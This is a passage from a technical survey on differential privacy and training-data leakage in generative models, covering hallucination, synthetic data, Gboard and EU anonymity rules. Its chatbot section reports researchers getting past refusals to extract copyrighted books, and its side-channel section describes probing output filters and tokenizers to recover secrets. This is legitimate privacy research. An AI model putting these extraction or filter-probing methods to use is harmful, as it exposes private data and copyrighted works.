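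The accompanying proof gives a higher upper bound on leakage for diffusion models, but this does not establish that they leak more. The experiments also used a different attack on each kind of model. The attack on the diffusion model was a version of LiRA, while the attack on the GAN used the discriminator's output, which is unavailable to someone who receives only the generator. A stronger attack on the GAN might narrow the gap.

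Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, found almost no leakage from diffusion models trained with DP on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Their attack measures how well the network reconstructs an image and estimates how closely other training images surround it. On models trained without DP, it identified 22.4% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Neither this attack nor four older ones identified more than 1.8% when the models were trained with DP.

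Attack scores were about equally low at ε = 1, 4 and 10, although the theoretical limits differ greatly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DP limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7% at ε = 1 and 55% at ε = 4, and sets no limit at ε = 10. Each model trained on only 1,000 images, so the noise may have prevented it from learning much about any of them. The comparison includes no measure of image quality, so it does not rule this out.

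### False statements

DP can also make a language model less accurate about facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained. They then asked the model to write an article for each title. A second language model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article.

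On the AI articles, 37.7% of the claims were correct after fine-tuning without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for GPT-J before fine-tuning. On the science articles, the scores were 56.1%, 53.6% and 53.5%, compared with 52.1% before fine-tuning. The private models were thus about as accurate as the original model. The main drawback of DP here was that they learned few of the new facts. The researchers found no significant loss of the knowledge gained in pretraining.

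Automatic checking is imperfect, so graduate students also judged claims about 30 of the AI topics. Among the articles with higher automatic scores, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's claims.

The loss was larger when DP covered pretraining. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI articles, compared with 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many weights. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 2 2B scored 50.3%. GPT-2 XL, which predates those articles, scored 39.1%.

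This happens partly because DP training spreads probability over more next tokens. At each position, the researchers counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability, and the number grew as ε fell. Some of the additional tokens lead to false statements. A higher sampling temperature also spreads probability, but the tokens stay in the same order when ranked by probability. On the new articles, DP training changed that order too, so greedy decoding would not fully solve the problem.

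In another experiment, a small GPT-2 trained on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The thresholds depend on the model and the dataset, but the mechanism that protects a secret in one record also makes a rare public fact hard to learn.

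A developer could miss this loss by checking only perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. On many science topics, the model with ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private model but made more false statements.

### Synthetic text

A hospital that wants to share its records can fine-tune a language model on them and publish text it generates. If the fine-tuning satisfies DP, the guarantee also covers the text. Without DP, the text can reveal which records the model trained on, as Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo*.

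They also found that canaries designed for attacks on models work less well when the attacker sees only the generated text. Mitchell and colleagues developed a more sensitive test, in which they fine-tuned a second model on 100,000 synthetic e-mails and attacked that model. The second model picked up small changes in wording that comparisons with individual e-mails can miss, and it completed parts of some original canaries. Releasing only the first model's text still provided substantial protection.

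Another approach is to have a language model rewrite each record before training. In October 2026, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this with DP-SGD on 5,000 artificial patient records in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. They added 100 canary patients, each taking a drug with an invented name such as "Mabsartinib", and included between 1 and 64 copies of each canary. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b and measured how strongly each model associated the canary patients with their drugs.

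Models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 leaked little, even for canaries with 64 copies, where the group guarantee of ε = 512 is too weak to be meaningful. But they predicted new medical records less well than most of the other models. Removing names and addresses did not reduce leakage much, because the filter did not classify the drug as personal information. The goldfish loss also protected privacy poorly, as expected for a secret of only a few tokens.

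Telling the rewriting model to replace any rare detail that could identify a patient gave the best balance, substantially reducing leakage while hardly affecting the models' ability to predict records. Larger rewriting models generally protected privacy better.

Rewriting offers no DP guarantee, since the rewriting model may miss a revealing detail. It might catch an invented drug name, which is unusually easy to spot, but miss a revealing combination of common conditions. Replacing details can also introduce errors. In the researchers' example, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay ends up taking imatinib, a cancer drug. A model can learn such false associations without doing noticeably worse on a test of how well it predicts text.

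### Why a very large ε can still stop known attacks

In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) found that DP strongly protected a repeated secret even though the formal guarantee was too weak to ensure any protection. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text that contained about 92 copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831", or 0.25% of the training samples. Without DP, the fully fine-tuned model could output the code. At ε = 50, the code became much harder to recover, although the guarantee for all 92 copies together is only ε = 4,600.

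In a separate membership test on the larger GPT-2 XL, the attack's AUC fell from 0.978 without DP to about 0.58 with it. Reducing ε further made little difference.

One reason for such results is that the privacy calculation assumes an attacker who sees the noisy update at every step and a record whose gradient always has the maximum length after clipping. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model, after later updates have partly obscured the effects of earlier ones. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) proposes an estimate of privacy loss for such an attacker. The estimate predicted audit results well for image classifiers and for Gemma 2 fine-tuned on conversations, but it is a heuristic and cannot replace the formal bound.

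Another reason is that small losses of confidence compound over a long passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.6. If DP training lowers each token's probability to 0.8, the passage has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. A moderate loss of confidence can therefore prevent extraction while leaving enough evidence for a membership attack.

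Researchers disagree about how far developers should rely on DP-SGD with a large ε. Du and colleagues conclude that even a large ε substantially lowers the risk. Aerni and colleagues' tests on image classifiers also support DP-SGD as a practical defence when ε is too large for a useful formal guarantee. Marek and colleagues, however, recommend a very small ε. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a good test result for one model may not carry over to a model trained with other settings.

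The known attacks may also be too weak to detect all the leakage. Du and colleagues point out that under DP with ε = 1, a membership attack could still be right up to 73% of the time, well above what their attack achieved. Mitchell and colleagues' canaries have since revealed leaks in DP-trained models that other canaries missed.

At ε = 50, the extraction bound gives no useful guarantee even for a random 20-digit number. A developer who chooses an ε this large is therefore relying on tests, as with any heuristic defence, and should run them with strong canaries on the same model that users will receive. DP-SGD still has a practical advantage over filters and rewriting, because it does not require identifying which details are sensitive.

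## What released and deployed systems show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had trained or fine-tuned the models themselves, so they knew the training data and the defence. Outsiders who test a commercial system rarely know either. Recovering a long training passage shows that the system leaks training data, but recovering nothing is inconclusive, because the passage may have been missing from the training data, the model may not have memorized it, or a safeguard may have blocked that particular attack.

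### Books in open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can calculate how likely those models are to produce a given passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was in the training data of Pythia and Meta's Llama models. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the rest to include popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

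The usual test, a 50-token prompt and an exact 50-token continuation, was repeated every ten characters throughout each book. This takes about 27,000 calculations for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing the continuation. Coverage is the share of the book's characters in at least one extractable passage.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, where coverage was about 96%. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for that Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey.

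| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

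All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data does not show that a model memorized it. Size explains only part of the difference. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but 4% and 6% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more of particular books than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to training choices, but outsiders cannot tell which choices mattered.

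An average over the whole collection hides the differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. That could mean it had memorized 0.6% of every book or, if the books were equally long, all of 1,200 books and nothing of the others. Random sampling is also unlikely to reveal which books are affected, since a test of 10,000 passages has only about a 5% chance of including one from a particular book.

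Two checks indicate that high coverage reflects memorization rather than luck. Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely quoted passages from one of the Books3 titles, such as verses from the King James Bible. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained, no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

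Low coverage is weaker evidence against memorization than high coverage is for it, because coverage can depend heavily on prompt length. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The exact-match test also misses near-verbatim copies.

This method would be of little use for pirating a book, because the prompts already contain much of the text. But Llama 3.1 70B could also generate a nearly exact copy of the entire first Harry Potter book from its first few words, with the researchers' code supplying the chapter headings. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues stress that most of the books they tested are not memorized this thoroughly.

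### Books from production chatbots

A chatbot's users normally see only its answers. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, including some for copyrighted text, and may also filter prompts and outputs. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around ChatGPT's safeguards with a simple attack and extracted training text word for word. They did not look for long stretches of copyrighted books in that study or in their 2025 work.

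In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four chatbot models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long runs of text that matched the original almost exactly. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
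| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These figures can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported one run with the settings that worked best. They also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Even so, most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the most, with at least 94% of each of four books, two under copyright and two whose copyright had expired.

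GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its low score is evidence that refusals can limit copying, but it does not measure how much of the book the model memorized. A different attack might have recovered more, or the model might have memorized little beyond that chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All except xAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, although the researchers do not link this to their findings. When the 90 days ended, their method still worked on some of the systems. The four companies have since released newer models, and these results cannot show whether those leak more or less.

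A lack of evidence of memorization can matter in court. When Ahmed and colleagues published their study, US judges had decided two lawsuits over language model training, one of them against Meta. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Kadrey, who sued Meta, may have had little evidence to find, since no model that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorized much of his novel *Sandman Slim*. But with long prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in that case.

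### A keyboard trained with differential privacy

Google uses differential privacy for the language models that correct typing and suggest words in Gboard, its Android keyboard. It trains them by federated learning, in which many phones contribute to one shared model. In the older system, each phone calculated a gradient from its own text and sent the gradient to Google. Users could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their phones, but they could not check what Google's servers did with the gradients.

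Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, an announcement of 2 October 2026, describes a new system whose guarantee outsiders can verify. The paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gives the details. Phones now encrypt the training text itself and upload it to a server, where only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. This protected part of the server hides data from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running.

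Before uploading data, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process it. A separate key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Anyone can read the training program in the log and check how it limits each phone's influence, adds noise and calculates the privacy loss. Outsiders can also rebuild the surrounding software from its public source code and confirm that it matches the version in the log.

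#### How strong the guarantee is

The privacy unit is a device, so the guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, however often its owner types the same thing. The paper does not give an ε. It uses zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant that measures privacy loss with one number, ρ. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The best English model from the new system has a ρ of 0.215. The English model then in use has a ρ of 0.641 when calculated for the same noise method. The table converts both to ε and gives the highest possible success rate for an attacker with one guess. These limits come from the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise, which gives a tighter bound than ε does.

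| Model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Random four-digit PIN | Yes/no fact, guessed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier production model | 0.641 | 8.3 | 0.48% | 87% |
| New system | 0.215 | 4.7 | 0.11% | 74% |

The limit for the PIN would be about 41% for the earlier model and 1% for the new one if calculated from ε alone. If someone types the same PIN on a phone and a tablet, the two devices count separately, and the new model's limit rises from 0.11% to 0.8%.

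Google compared the models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same. Much of the privacy gain came from better scheduling. The older system had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so one phone could take part up to eight times in 5,000 training rounds. The new system collected 11.8 million uploads before training began and spread them evenly, so no phone took part more than three times. This cut the noise needed for the same guarantee, ρ = 0.232, by almost half.

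#### What remains a matter of trust

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses. These matter more than in the older system, where the text stayed on the phone, because an attacker who defeated the hardware could now read the uploaded text. Google can also keep part of the processing secret if it applies that part to each user's data separately. This does not weaken the device-level guarantee, because the public program still limits each device's influence afterwards, but it means outsiders cannot see everything that happens to the text.

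Most Gboard users will not read the training program, so they depend on independent experts to read it. They can also opt out of contributing data. The proof limits how much the finished models can leak, but the paper reports no extraction or membership attacks on them, so the actual leakage is unknown.

The largest model Google has trained with the new system has 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Google would need faster hardware and better communication between its servers to train much larger models this way. No comparable public check exists for the training of the four chatbot models that Ahmed and colleagues tested.

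### When a model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous therefore avoids many legal duties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the law, set out its test for whether a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

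The opinion considers two ways to obtain personal data about people in the training set, directly from the model or through queries. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of either must be insignificant for each person, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A low average extraction rate therefore cannot establish anonymity if a few people remain exposed. Refusals and output filters can help against queries, but they do not protect data in weights that an attacker can examine directly.

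Authorities decide case by case and may expect more testing for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB treats a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also considers whether the developer used effective privacy techniques, such as differential privacy, but no single measure is conclusive. The developer must document the design, the tests and their results. If an authority cannot confirm from this documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

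The EDPB's later draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), covers anonymous data in general and comes closer to the logic of differential privacy. Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person. A dataset that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but may still be anonymous. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

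The draft suggests testing whether an inference about John Smith is meaningful by running the same process with and without his data. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from information about the population and does not count against anonymity. A bank can learn from old loans which applicants are likely to default, and apply the pattern to a new customer, without making the loan data personal. The 2014 opinion that the draft updates had no such exception for what a smoking study reveals about smokers in general.

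The draft's comparison resembles the definition of differential privacy, but it removes all data relating to John Smith, including what other people wrote about him, while user-level differential privacy removes only what he contributed himself. For an address that three people wrote down, like Anna's, the developer would need the weaker guarantee that differential privacy gives for groups.

Second, the draft sets no number for how similar the two results must be. *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata's commentary on the draft, notes that the draft also gives no advice on when to use differential privacy. A developer with a valid proof would therefore still have to persuade an authority that the remaining risk is insignificant. With a guarantee as strong as the one for Google's new keyboard model, this should be easy for a random ten-digit number, because an attacker's chance of guessing it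 would be at most about 6 in a billion. It would be much harder for a yes/no diagnosis, where the attacker's success rate could rise from 50% to 74% under the same guarantee. The developer would then need other evidence, such as the results of strong attacks on the finished model.

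## What a guarantee for the whole pipeline requires

A proof for DP-SGD covers only training, from the dataset that enters it to the finished weights. Developers also clean the data, build a tokenizer and choose the learning rate before training, and they may add a filter between the model and its users afterwards. If any of these steps uses the private data, the whole system can leak far more than the training guarantee allows, even when the proof for DP-SGD is correct.

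*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls such leaks privacy side channels. An end-to-end guarantee has to cover them, because it limits how much the answers users get can depend on whether a person's data were collected.

### How deduplication weakens the guarantee

Suppose a company collects 256 images that all resemble one photograph but do not resemble each other closely. Without the photograph, deduplication finds no near-copies and keeps all 256. If the company adds the photograph, deduplication treats the 256 images as near-copies of it and deletes them. Adding one image to the collection therefore removes 256 images from the dataset that reaches DP-SGD.

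Such a set of images is easy to construct. Deduplication software often represents each image as a list of numbers and measures similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. If the threshold is 0.9, an attacker can make images that each have a similarity of 0.9 to the photograph but only 0.9² = 0.81 to one another.

Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 such images around one target picture from CIFAR-10. They deduplicated the data and trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some with the target in the original data and some without it. They then inferred whether the target had been included by testing whether the planted images had survived deduplication. They used the attack's success to estimate a lower bound on the privacy loss of the whole system at δ = 10⁻⁵.

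| ε for DP-SGD alone | Estimated ε for the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

These results don't contradict the theorem for DP-SGD, because group privacy for 256 records allows a far higher ε than the attack found. The exact figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Counting errors in 128 models can't measure a ratio as large as e²², so the higher estimates must depend on an assumption about how the attack's scores are distributed. The basic finding holds as long as the lower bound on the attack's ε is above the ε for training.

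The attacker in this experiment could add images to the training data, and one image is often enough. If the software deletes every copy of a repeated image, the attacker can plant a single mislabelled copy of the target and check whether the model learned the wrong label. In tests without DP, this attack identified 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while the best attack on models trained without deduplication identified 6.3%.

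For text, Debenedetti and colleagues describe how an attacker can recover a missing word, such as the diagnosis on a medical form, when they know the rest of the form. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants passages with pieces of the completed form between two unusual phrases. If the guess is right, deduplication deletes the copied pieces, leaving the two phrases side by side. The attacker then checks which pair of phrases the model predicts best.

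Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because they consider the risk from repeated text greater. A company whose data no outsider can influence is at less risk from planted near-copies. But if it deduplicates, it still can't quote the ε for DP-SGD as the guarantee for the whole pipeline, because a DP guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has arranged.

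### Filters that consult the training data

*Privacy and Accuracy-Aware AI/ML Model Deduplication* (2025) requires a "data independent function" for the post-processing rule. An output filter that blocks verbatim training text does not meet this requirement, because it has to look that text up.

Suppose one document contains a certain sentence, and a user writes a prompt that makes the model produce this sentence 90% of the time. If the document was in the training data, the filter blocks the sentence every time. If it was not, the sentence gets through. DP would require

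0.9 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

so no ε is large enough unless δ is at least 0.9. Training the model with DP-SGD doesn't help, because the leak comes from the filter. This is what Debenedetti and colleagues mean when they describe the filter's sensitivity as unbounded.

An attacker can easily get a model to produce a chosen sentence by writing it several times in the prompt and stopping just before the end of the last copy. A capable model will nearly always complete the sentence, so if it does not, the filter has probably intervened.

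Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose filter blocked code resembling its training data. They tested whether Copilot would reproduce code from changes made over the years to tqdm, a popular open-source project. With the filter on, it could reproduce every tested change made after October 2021. They concluded that the training data was last collected around that month, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time. For earlier changes, the attack sometimes missed code that had probably been in the training data.

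The tqdm code was public, so this revealed little of value. In a more worrying experiment, the researchers gave GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, a filter containing 1,000 private cryptographic keys that the models had not been trained on. Starting from the standard first line of a key file, they tested possible next tokens one at a time and recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average. A company's filter could therefore leak a secret that its model had never memorized.

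Filters can also expose the people who use a system. Some services store everyone's queries and reject new ones that look too similar to a stored query, since an attacker may be trying many small variations on one input. An attacker can find out whether somebody else has already submitted an image by submitting it and seeing whether the service rejects it. In a test with 1,000 images that had been submitted and 1,000 that had not, this method made no mistakes. A guarantee for the training data does not cover these queries.

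### Tokenizers built on private text

Language models use a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which developers usually build by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters or word pieces that occur together most often in a body of text. If two pairs are tied for the last place in the vocabulary, one person's document can determine which is added. Because the procedure has no randomness, it then cannot satisfy DP for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

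Users normally can't see the vocabulary, but an attacker can work it out from the limit on how much text the model reads at once. Suppose this limit is N tokens. The attacker states a fact at the start of the prompt, adds 3N/4 copies of a character string, and then asks about the fact. If the string is a single token, everything fits and the model answers correctly. If it takes two tokens, the copies alone exceed the limit and the model no longer sees the fact.

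Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary in this way, using about 820 million queries. The vocabulary included Reddit usernames, such as "TheNitromeFan". Learning how the model splits a particular text takes far fewer queries, about 30,000 per megabyte. GPT-2's vocabulary came from public web pages, but one built from a hospital's own notes might include a rare surname or the name of an experimental drug.

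### Looking at the data and tuning the model

Developers often study their data before they decide how to apply DP. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), which proposes a public register of systems that use DP, treats data cleaning, exploratory analysis and the choice of training settings as sources of privacy loss. Organizations would describe these steps in the register and state whether they counted the resulting privacy loss.

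Rebalancing is another such step. If a dataset has few examples of a rare condition, a developer may include each of them several times. Lau and Passerat-Palmbach (2021), in *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques*, tested this on simple regression models trained with DP and found that the measured ε rose with the amount of copying. The evidence is limited because copying also enlarges the dataset, which reduces the noise that the training algorithm adds, but the trend continued at a nominal ε of 500, where the algorithm adds very little noise anyway. The trend is also what we would expect from group privacy.

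Hyperparameter tuning is easy to overlook because the developer throws away most of the models. Suppose a team trains ten models with different learning rates and keeps the best. If each run has ε = 1, basic composition gives the whole search ε = 10. If the team did its test runs without DP, it has no bound on what the choice of learning rate reveals about the training data.

Stopping the search at random can reduce the cost. Suppose each run, including the random choice of settings and the scoring of the model, satisfies pure DP with the same ε. After every run, the team stops with probability γ, and at the end it releases only the best model. Let q be the probability that one run produces a particular model and r the probability that one run produces a better one. If there are no ties, the team releases that model with probability

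γ × q / (γ + (1 − γ) × r)²

Adding one record to the data changes q and r by a factor of at most e^ε each. Because r is squared, the whole expression changes by at most e^(3ε). With γ = 0.1, the team trains ten models on average, but the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, the same bound as for training and releasing three. The number of runs has to stay secret, and the score must come from public data or have its own DP guarantee.

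### Training that shuffles instead of sampling

The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes independent random sampling, or Poisson sampling. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, because equal batches suit the hardware better and picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow. Developers still report the ε for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD, noted that they too shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

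*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can greatly understate the privacy loss. The paper compared the two methods for a single pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Noise σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

Shuffling puts each record in exactly one batch per pass, so an attacker who knows all the other records can learn about the target even from batches that do not contain it. If 9,999 of 10,000 batches look exactly as they would without the target, it must be in the remaining one. Under Poisson sampling the batches are independent, so the attacker cannot use the target's absence from one batch to infer whether it is in another.

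For large enough values of ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling. But a developer can't know in advance that the reported figure errs on the safe side.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measures leakage from models trained with shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) compares the usefulness of models trained with shuffling and with Poisson sampling when the privacy guarantee for each is calculated correctly. It reports no known case, at that time, of training with Poisson sampling on a very large dataset. A year later, VaultGemma's guarantee relied on random sampling. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

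A developer can fix the mismatch by changing the code or the calculation. Chua and colleagues point out that shuffling never gives a weaker guarantee than processing the data in a fixed order, and the fixed order is easy to analyse. At σ = 0.5, the fixed order gives ε ≈ 10.997, almost the same as their lower bound on ε for shuffling. A developer who wants a small ε and keeps the shuffled batches therefore has to add more noise.

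### Repairing the preprocessing

The simplest fix is to process each person's data separately, using rules that do not depend on anyone's private data. Converting every note to lower case, for example, adds no privacy loss, because adding one person to the collection still changes the processed dataset only by that person's notes.

Other steps need information about the whole dataset. A developer can get it from public sources, such as a published model's tokenizer, but suitable public data may not exist. The developer can also apply DP to the preprocessing and add its privacy loss to that of training, but this requires a private version of every step. *Differential privacy in statistical agencies challenges and opportunities* (2025) warns that this would mean rebuilding the whole process at a statistical agency, which fills gaps and reweights survey answers in complicated ways.

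Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, keep the ordinary preprocessing and calculate how much it weakens the guarantee. They treat each record as a list of numbers with length at most 1, and compare datasets in which one record has been replaced. They also assume that the preprocessing itself is not random. Two quantities describe how sensitive it is to a change of one record:

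- Δ∞ is the largest number of other records that it then treats differently.
- Δ₂ is the largest distance by which any of these records moves. Deleting a record counts as a distance of 1.

The training algorithm needs two guarantees, both in terms of Rényi DP at a chosen order α, which sets how the comparison weighs rare outcomes. The ordinary guarantee, ε(α), applies when one record changes completely. The second, ε̃(α, τ), which Hu and colleagues call smooth Rényi DP, applies when any number of records change, as long as the distances between the original and changed records add up to no more than τ.

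With preprocessing included, the privacy loss at order α is at most the larger of

(αc₁ − 1)/(c₁(α − 1)) × ε̃(αc₁, Δ₂Δ∞) + ε((αc₁ − 1)/(c₁ − 1))

and

(αc₂ − 1)/(c₂(α − 1)) × ε(αc₂) + ε̃((αc₂ − 1)/(c₂ − 1), Δ₂Δ∞)

where the analyst may choose any c₁ and c₂ above 1.

The proof uses an intermediate dataset. Going from the first processed dataset to the intermediate one shifts the other records, which the smooth guarantee covers. Going from the intermediate dataset to the second processed one replaces a single record, which the ordinary guarantee covers. The fractions come from joining the two steps, and the two expressions cover both directions of the comparison.

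For algorithms that add Laplace noise to a result, a common way to achieve pure DP, the theorem takes a much simpler form. If the remaining constants equal 1, the total is

ε × (1 + Δ₂Δ∞)

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, and the developer replaces 500 missing values with the average of the other 9,500. Changing one record can affect all 500 replacements, but it moves each by at most 2/9,500. Multiplying 500 by 2/9,500 gives about 0.105, so ε rises by only about 11%. Basic group privacy would multiply ε by about 500.

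The same formula gives a much worse result for deduplication. If no record has more than ten near-copies in its cluster, Δ∞ can be 20. Deletion makes Δ₂ equal to 1, so the total is 21 times the original ε. Hu and colleagues correctly call this a constant increase, but it turns an ε of 2 into 42. Moving near-copies to the centre of their cluster instead of deleting them would increase ε much less, to 1.2 times the original if the clusters have a radius of 0.01.

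The theorem applies only to a stated collection of possible datasets, such as those with no large clusters. Without that restriction, one record can determine what happens to all the others, and the bound is no better than group privacy. Hu and colleagues reply that sensible analysts do not work with the datasets this excludes, but an attacker who plants near-copies creates one.

They therefore add a test, worked out for a pipeline that simplifies the data and then runs DP gradient descent. Before training, the algorithm counts how many records would have to change to make the dataset unsafe and adds random noise to the count. It trains only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold, which is 14.5 when the test uses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise keeps a decision not to train from revealing much about any one record. The resulting guarantee holds for every dataset, with the test's ε added to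 the total.

This method still mostly does not cover fine-tuning a language model. The bounds for gradient-based training require a known limit on how quickly the gradient changes as a record changes, and nobody has a useful limit for a large language model. The main results also include no bound for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with random batches.

More recent work includes private preprocessing in the privacy calculation from the start. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that turn private tables into synthetic ones. Such a system may have to discover which categories occur in the data and divide ages or incomes into ranges. It then measures selected statistics, and may also fine-tune a language model to write text for each row.

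Different kinds of DP suit different steps, and converting them all to one common form usually overstates the total privacy loss. Ganev and colleagues describe each step by the distribution of its possible privacy loss and combine the distributions, which lets the system add less noise for the same ε. This method requires the developer to fix the sequence of steps and their privacy settings in advance. If later settings depend on earlier results, the researchers use a simpler measure, Gaussian DP, whose parameters μ combine by the same square-root rule as the private steps of Cheng and colleagues' image sampler.

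### From a hospital's notes to its answers

A hypothetical hospital illustrates how these privacy losses add up. It has 100,000 clinical notes on 20,000 patients, with at most 20 notes per patient, and it fine-tunes a public language model on them to answer questions from staff. Training makes one shuffled pass through the notes in 10,000 batches of ten, with σ = 0.5. The software's calculation assumes Poisson sampling and gives ε = 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which the hospital announces.

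The table follows the data from collection to the finished service. The last column gives costs in terms of μ.

| Step | Cost in the first version | Reason | Repair | Cost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a record | Up to 20 times the ε for one note | Each note is a separate record | Treat all of a patient's notes as one record | Counted under training |
| Inspecting the data | No finite ε | Engineers choose settings from exact counts | Use noisy counts | 0.1 |
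| Masking names | None | Public software handles each note separately | None needed | 0 |
| Deduplication | No useful limit | One patient's note can remove other patients' notes | Compare notes only within a patient's file, and delete the wording of blank forms | 0 |
| Rebalancing | Not counted | The hospital copies notes on rare diagnoses | Weight diagnoses by national figures, then clip | 0 |
| Tokenizer | No finite ε | The vocabulary comes from the notes | Keep the public model's tokenizer | 0 |
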